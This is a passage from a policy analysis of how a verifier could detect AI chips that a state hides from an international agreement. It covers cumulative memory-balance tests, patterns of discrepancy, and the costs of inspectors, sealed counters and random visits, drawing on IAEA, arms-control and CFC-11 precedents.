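Some errors cancel out when the yearly excesses are added together. One year's closing stock is the next year's opening stock, so if the verifier overestimates it by 100,000 stacks, the first year's excess is too small by that amount and the second year's is too large by the same amount. This also limits what a state can gain by exaggerating its stock. If it claims in December that 580,000 missing stacks are in a warehouse, it starts January with 580,000 stacks that it must eventually use, show or invent an explanation for.

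Cumulative tests only work this well if the errors differ from year to year. A verifier that believes the yield is 95% when it is really 92% will make the same mistake every year, and adding up the years adds up the mistake. These are the chances of detecting 60,000 hidden chips a year with one cumulative test:

| Years | All errors independent | Supply error independent, yield error constant | All errors constant |
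|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 27% | 27% |
| 5 | 75% | 57% | 27% |
| 10 | 95% | 69% | 27% |

If all the errors are constant, ten years of data are no better than one, and the state will have hidden 600,000 chips.

The wafer estimates for TSMC suggest that constant errors are a problem. Epoch AI's figure was above SemiAnalysis's in all four quarters of 2025. Random differences would have tended to cancel, but Epoch AI's total for the year is still about 8% higher, at 1,278,000 wafers against 1,185,000. One explanation Epoch AI gives is that it divides TSMC's revenue by a fixed price of $20,000 per wafer. Adding more quarters calculated at that price would not remove the difference, but raising the price to about $21,600, which is within Epoch AI's own range, would remove all of it.

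Sandia National Laboratories is more hopeful, arguing that even biases behave like random errors over long enough periods. This is reasonable for a scale that technicians recalibrate every few months, since each calibration brings a new small error. The IAEA also treats such short-term errors as random but separates them from biases that last for the whole period. An assumption about yield or stacks per chip can last for years, especially if the declaring state supplied it and benefits from it.

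Extra sources help only if their errors differ. Suppose the verifier averages its memory count with a packaging count whose supply figure also has a 5% error, independent of the error in the memory supply figure. The standard error falls from 58,000 to 44,000. Adding more such counts can't bring it below 22,500 while they all rely on the same estimate of yield.

Inspectors reduce lasting errors by measuring a standard, an object whose true value they know. A chip verifier could likewise test its method on a company willing to reveal its production. Amazon's disclosure about its Trainium2 chips accidentally provided such a test. But a correction learned from Amazon or TSMC might not apply to SMIC, whose yields and production times differ.

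### What different discrepancies suggest

The size of a gap is only part of the evidence, because different kinds of cheating leave different patterns. Each also has innocent explanations, which the verifier should rule out first:

| Pattern | Innocent explanations | Guilty explanations | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips attest than the state declared | Old or imported chips in the tally; dies counted as chips | Undeclared production | Sort the identities by certificate, year and package |
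| Identities with valid certificates are on no list | Clerical error; test samples; a replaced key | Secret chips that reached ordinary users | Trace the lot and ask about the chips made beside them |
| Inputs are well above the declaration | Time lag; low yield; unrecorded stock | Secret chips; memory saved for later use | Examine failed packages and stored stacks |
| Inputs are well below the declaration | Missed supply; chips with fewer stacks or none | Invented chips that cover for secret ones | X-ray sample chips and read their memory's serial numbers |
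| A growing share of declared chips is silent | Faster growth; full warehouses; a shortage of power | Declared chips moved to a secret site | Ask to see silent chips picked at random |
| The counts agree almost perfectly every year | Better data than the verifier thought | Records adjusted to fit | Compare them with sources outside the state's control |

The two patterns that involve attested identities are the most serious, because they don't depend on an estimate. If the tally correctly shows 1,000,001 of this year's chips and the state declared 1,000,000, the declaration is wrong, though the verifier still has to find out whether the cause was fraud or a typing mistake.

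A rising share of silent chips may only reflect rising output. If chips take five weeks to report, about 10% of the year's chips will be silent at the end of December if output is steady, but 13% if output doubles during the year, because more of the chips are recent. The verifier should therefore compare the number of silent chips with production in the last few weeks rather than with the annual total.

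In the worked case, the 10,000 unexplained silent chips deserve attention before the 68,750 suggested by the memory count. They are fewer, but the state has already said they exist, and the verifier has a list of their identities. If 1,000 of them had gone to a secret site, a verifier that asked to see 22 at random would have a 90% chance of picking at least one that the state could not produce.

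Near-perfect agreement can be suspicious. With a standard error of 58,000 chips, an honest count should fall within 5,000 of the declaration only about 7% of the time. If this happens five years in a row, either the verifier's data are much better than it believed or someone has been choosing the yield and stock figures to make the totals match. A state can do this if it knows which memory sales the verifier can see, so the verifier should keep some of its sources secret.

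## How much presence at the fab the cross-check can replace

In the worked case, the memory balance left 68,750 chips in doubt, and better statistics could not have shown whether they existed. An inspector counting packages at the end of the production line would have known, unless the state had packaged the chips somewhere else. This section examines what a verifier loses when a state refuses permanent inspectors, and how much of that it can recover by other means.

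*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests inspectors at a fab could check that the fab stays within a maximum output, makes only authorised designs and builds the agreed governance mechanisms into its chips. Baker would also have them look for undeclared machines and hidden rooms. It would also be useful for inspectors to watch keys being issued and confirm scrap. The fab isn't always the best place to do these jobs.

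| Job | What remote counts replace | What they only support | What they cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting output | A rough yearly total | A precise total, which needs good data on supply and yield | Chips that don't report and use unknown inputs |
| Checking the agreed features | A check that reporting chips have a valid key and approved firmware | Choosing chips for a laboratory to examine | Flaws in the circuits; chips without the features |
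| Watching the issue of keys | Nothing, if the state's own firm issues them | Choosing identities for spot checks | A silent chip that shares another chip's key |
| Confirming scrap | Nothing | Estimating how much scrap there should be | Good dies that the fab recorded as failures |
| Noticing undeclared lines | Nothing | Showing that memory is missing | Where the line is, or whether it uses undeclared inputs |

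An inspector in the fab can count wafers, but many of them carry phone chips, so the end of the packaging line is a better place to count AI chips. However, an inspector at the fab can see where the logic dies go, which no remote count can show. In the running example, the dies for the secret chips would fill roughly four boxes of wafers a week. An inspector at the gate who could open the boxes might notice AI wafers leaving for an undeclared plant.

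Scher and Thiergart point out that remote checks depend on manufacturers building the right mechanisms into the chips and protecting them from tampering. But an inspector in the fab can't check the agreed features by watching wafers go past, because that doesn't show what a circuit does. Baker considers inspecting the chip-making machines instead, and expects this to be harder, more disruptive and worse for secrecy.

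The verifier would do better to take finished chips apart in a laboratory. A random sample of a few hundred would probably be enough to detect that a feature had been disabled in 1% of chips, and the verifier could collect it without entering a plant. Avellar suggests requesting the return of exported chips at short notice, and a treaty could use the same method. The laboratory work is the weak point, because matching a scanned circuit to its design code is still an open problem, according to Baker and colleagues.

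Experts disagree about whether such hardware can ever be secure enough for rival states. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, optimists think it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars to reach production at scale, and pessimists think it is impossible. If the pessimists are right, adding inspectors in the fab wouldn't solve the problem, but adding them in data centres might, since Scher and Thiergart think physical access can often replace technical methods.

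Inspectors can certify keys and examine scrap outside the fab, at a depot or in storage. The scrap includes whole wafers that break or fail partway through production, if the state agrees to keep them.

An undeclared line could be inside a declared fab or somewhere else. Inspectors at the fab could compare the building with its declared floor plan and watch the gates for new machines, but this would not help them find a plant in another city. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a covert fab for frontier chips today, because it would be too large and complex. A packaging line would probably be easier to hide, and it could use dies from the declared fab. Whistleblowers may be the best hope of finding one. Baker and colleagues say whistleblower programmes need relatively little preparation, but that their success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

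Chips built without the agreed features are the hardest case for a remote verifier. They send no attestations, so they can be detected only by counting inputs or by finding the physical chips. If they also use ordinary phone memory, as Huawei's Ascend 950PR seems to, counting HBM won't reveal them either. Someone would have to come across the physical chips, perhaps in a repair shop or on a packaging line.

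### Packaging and memory plants as alternatives

A packaging plant looks like the easiest of the three kinds of plant to open to the verifier. A rival's engineers could learn a lot from the machines and process steps in a logic fab. At a packaging plant, the verifier needs access only to the end of the line, where finished packages come out of their final test. The declaration already includes the packaging yield, so a count there would reveal little more. The state might still worry about exposing the names of the plant's customers and their unreleased designs.

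Memory plants are harder to judge. An inspector could stay in the area where workers test finished stacks, away from the wafer processing. But China's HBM yields are still low, which gives its memory makers good reason to hide their progress. A plant might also contain foreign machines obtained in breach of US export controls, and its owner wouldn't want an American inspector to read their labels.

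Baker's history of nuclear negotiations suggests that a state's objections depend on what it has to lose. Major uranium producers opposed safeguards on mining and ore processing, and Japan wanted especially strict confidentiality rules for inspectors. The nuclear-weapon states eased fears that other countries' industries would be at a disadvantage by offering to accept safeguards on their own commercial plants. A verifier could likewise open its own packaging plants to inspection. If the verifier were the US, the offer would mean little unless it included plants in Taiwan, where TSMC packages most leading American AI chips.

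Negotiators have also found ways to let inspectors in without showing them everything. In Baker's examples, hosts escort the inspectors, check their equipment and cover sensitive parts of missiles, and some cameras record without sending live video abroad. Baker also quotes an IAEA report in which the agency said it knew of no substantiated leak of safeguards information since 1970.

Counting at the packaging plant misses any dies that disappear before they get there. Counting at a depot outside the plant is even less intrusive, but it leaves one more place where the state can divert chips.

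### Four arrangements

Suppose a state declares 1,000,000 chips a year and has one logic fab, one memory plant and one packaging plant. The four arrangements below differ only in inspectors' access to these plants. Under all four, inspectors may visit the state's data centres and warehouses.

Nuclear inspections give a rough idea of what fab inspections would cost. Baker puts the IAEA's verification budget at about $150 million in 2022, and DevelopmentAid's *IAEA confirms safeguards in place for 190 States in 2024* (2025) reports more than 3,000 inspections in 2024. Dividing the budget by the number of inspections gives about $50,000 per inspection, including the supporting laboratories and equipment. For permanent presence, the table uses an assumed 30 people at each plant and an invented cost of $300,000 per person.

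| Arrangement | Detection | What the state reveals | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote counts only | 95% chance of detecting 191,000 hidden chips | Its declaration and attestations | Analysts and servers |
| Remote counts plus sealed counters or cameras at the packaging and memory plants | 95% chance of detecting about 40,000 | Output and yield at those plants, week by week | $1.2 million for monthly service visits, plus equipment |
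| Remote counts plus random or triggered visits to the same plants | 90% chance of catching a run of 100,000 secret chips at the packaging plant | What inspectors see on the day | $2.5 million for 50 visits |
| Permanent presence at all three plants | Nearly every chip that passes through them | Much of how the plants work | $27 million for 90 people |

Even permanent inspectors would cost less than 0.3% of the value of the chips, since a million chips at $10,000 each are worth $10 billion. The main drawback of their presence is the loss of secrecy at the fab.

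A sealed counter could work like the automatic item counters the IAEA already installs in nuclear plants. It would scan each package as it entered and left the bonding machines, count the logic dies and memory stacks, and send the verifier a signed total once a week, without needing to keep any pictures. The table assumes that counters reduce the error on memory supply from 5% to 1%, and the error on packaging yield from two percentage points to half a point. The memory balance would then also be sensitive to chips from a secret packaging line, as long as their memory came through the counted plant.

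The state could try to route packages around the counter or place the counter in front of a staged scene. Avellar rates remote video inspections as only moderately effective, partly because AI can create a false video feed. A sealed device with its own camera is harder to fool than a video call that the plant controls, but someone still has to visit to check the seals and the layout of the line.

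Random visits catch a different kind of cheating. If the plant packages its 100,000 secret chips on separate days, it needs about one day in eleven. Inspectors who visit on 25 random days would have a 90% chance of arriving on one of those days. If the plant mixes secret and declared chips, inspectors can read the identities of packages on the line and later check whether the state has listed them. Since one package in eleven is secret, reading 25 on a single visit would give the same chance of finding a secret one.

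Both figures assume that the plant can't clear the line before the inspectors arrive. The IAEA's older agreements require at least 24 hours' notice, and its newer ones allow some inspections with two hours' notice or less. A day is probably long enough to remove a few trays of chips.

Inspectors also have to test the hardware they are shown. Avellar describes a 2026 US indictment alleging that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro sent servers to China and showed inspectors dummies with copied labels and serial numbers. At a packaging plant, inspectors should therefore make chips sign a fresh challenge instead of just reading their barcodes.

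Visits that only follow a discrepancy are cheaper, but they come too late if the discrepancy is too small to notice. In the worked case, the memory test would miss 100,000 hidden chips almost half the time. Asking for a visit can also look like an accusation. The IAEA has long had the right to conduct "special inspections", but Baker found that it rarely does so because states expect credible evidence of a violation first. The parties should agree in advance how large a discrepancy allows a visit. Regular random visits would also help, because an inspector's arrival would no longer imply suspicion.

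They should also decide who can block a visit. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a council that initially consists of the US and China approves challenge inspections and makes proactive decisions by consensus. If the consensus rule covers inspections, either country could veto a visit to its own plants.

Sealed counters and random visits look like the best combination. Ansari notes that physical inspections take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. The counters would provide it. Permanent inspectors in the fab would mainly add the ability to follow logic dies. This would help most against a chip that uses phone memory and is packaged on a secret line, because the memory counters and packaging inspectors would miss it, but its logic dies would still have to leave the fab.

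### What earlier inspections caught

The IAEA's experience suggests that access beyond the declared plants is more useful than extra staff inside them. Its routine checks of declared material missed secret facilities in several countries, including Iraq, which came close to making a bomb in the early 1990s. Governments then negotiated the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit almost any location and take samples. Once the IAEA is confident that a country has no secret facilities, it reduces its routine checks at the declared ones.

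Baker knows of no state that built a secret plant for making nuclear material while the protocol applied to it. This is encouraging, but a state that planned to cheat may have avoided signing. Even with the protocol, the IAEA often can't conclude that all of a country's nuclear material is in peaceful use. The IAEA reports that in 2024, 137 of the 182 states with comprehensive agreements also had the protocol. It reached that conclusion for 75 of the 137. For another 61, it could conclude only that declared material was in peaceful use.

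A chip verifier with the same rights would find less. Inspectors took samples at three suspected sites in Iran and found uranium particles at all of them, but a packaging line leaves no comparable trace once its machines are gone.

North Korea is the closest precedent for a false production total. In 1992, it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single campaign in 1990. Samples from the plant pointed to several campaigns over a longer period, and Baker recounts that the first inspections showed the country had processed more plutonium than it claimed. A chip cross-check would look for the same kind of disagreement between two kinds of evidence about the same production.

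But inspectors had to enter the plant to get those samples, and North Korea couldn't alter the radioactive decay that dated the plutonium. Manufacturers write the lot numbers on chips and the date codes on memory stacks themselves, so they could falsify them. Detection also didn't stop North Korea, which refused to let inspectors into two suspected waste sites and later left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons.

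Under the INF Treaty of 1987 and START I of 1991, the US and the Soviet Union kept a permanent presence at three missile assembly plants in total, monitoring the gates continuously. Thirty monitors lived and worked near a plant. They never went inside, but they checked everything leaving that was large enough to hold a banned missile, using an X-ray scanner if necessary. New START, which took effect in 2011, dropped this system, reportedly because it was expensive and not very useful, but kept declarations, unique identifiers and a yearly quota of inspections.

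That history supports replacing permanent monitors with good records and occasional visits, but missiles are much easier to check than chips. If a packed AI chip takes up 100 cubic centimetres, 100,000 of them fill 10 cubic metres, which fits easily in one lorry. Monitors at a packaging plant would have to search every van. Monitors at a fab would also have to tell AI wafers from phone wafers, which means opening the boxes that the fab's operator most wants to keep closed.

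Outsiders can sometimes detect secret production without entering any plant, as they did with CFC-11, a gas that damages the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol banned its production from 2010, and reported production had been close to zero since 2006. Yet *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka et al., 2018) reports that the amount in the air was falling more slowly than expected. By the paper's estimate, annual emissions rose by about 13,000 tonnes after 2012.

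Those measurements didn't show where the gas came from. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby et al., 2019) used stations in South Korea and Japan to trace about 7,000 tonnes a year to eastern China. That was at least 40 to 60% of the global rise. By 2019, global emissions had returned to roughly their earlier level.

CFC-11 escapes into the shared atmosphere, so scientists could track it with measurements that no government could edit. Even so, they didn't publish the rise in emissions until about six years after it began. A hidden chip releases nothing that a distant station could measure. The nearest equivalent for chips is foreign memory makers' sales records, which don't cover memory made domestically.

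### Concentrated supply and falling thresholds

Some researchers think chip production is relatively easy to monitor because so few plants can do it. If Anyone Builds It's *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring* estimates that probably only two or three plants support the TSMC process behind most AI chips, and argues that the supply chain would be hard to copy in secret. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, expects tracking new production to be considerably easier than finding chips already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten add that the small number of plants would let governments halt production if monitoring failed.

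This is convincing for TSMC, but the declaring state has its own fabs. It may also have only a few plants, so a small team of inspectors could still cover them. However, it lacks foreign suppliers whose records could contradict its own. Concentration is therefore a good argument for monitoring with access, but a much weaker one for a cross-check without access. Barnett also warns that tracking would become substantially harder if the supply chain spread out, and a state building up its own industry is likely to add plants.

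Another problem is that the number of hidden chips a state needs to break the agreement falls over time. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given AI capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a state needs 100,000 hidden chips today to do something the agreement prohibits, it would need only 10,000 in about two years at the slower rate, or in about seven months at the faster rate.

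Koopmanschap and Barten argue that tracking new chips can in principle work at any threshold, and that searches for hidden data centres will fail first. This is reasonable if inspectors follow every chip from the fab. But a cross-check has a margin of error that doesn't shrink when the threshold falls. Even with sealed counters, the verifier in the example can reliably detect hidden chips only if there are at least 40,000 of them. If the threshold starts at 100,000 chips and falls by a factor of three each year, it will drop below 40,000 after about ten months. The limits on AI research in Barnett's plan might slow this decline.

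Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think states could verify rules on data-centre computing after a few years of serious effort, even assuming rapid algorithmic progress and training spread over many small data centres. But their approach relies on special hardware in the data centres, so it can't check chips at a site the verifier doesn't know about. The verifier would still need a production count to learn that such chips might exist.

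A state that refuses inspectors may not be able to avoid them even by ceasing to make AI chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would stop AI chip production at any plant that the parties can't monitor. But *If Anyone Builds It* points out that even a complete ban would require some monitoring, to check that fabs were making only other kinds of chips.

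Baker found that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. The US and the Soviet Union, for example, accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. A chip agreement could start with remote counts and sealed counters at packaging plants. But it should include the right to random visits from the start, because falling thresholds could make the remote counts too imprecise before the parties had negotiated anything stronger.
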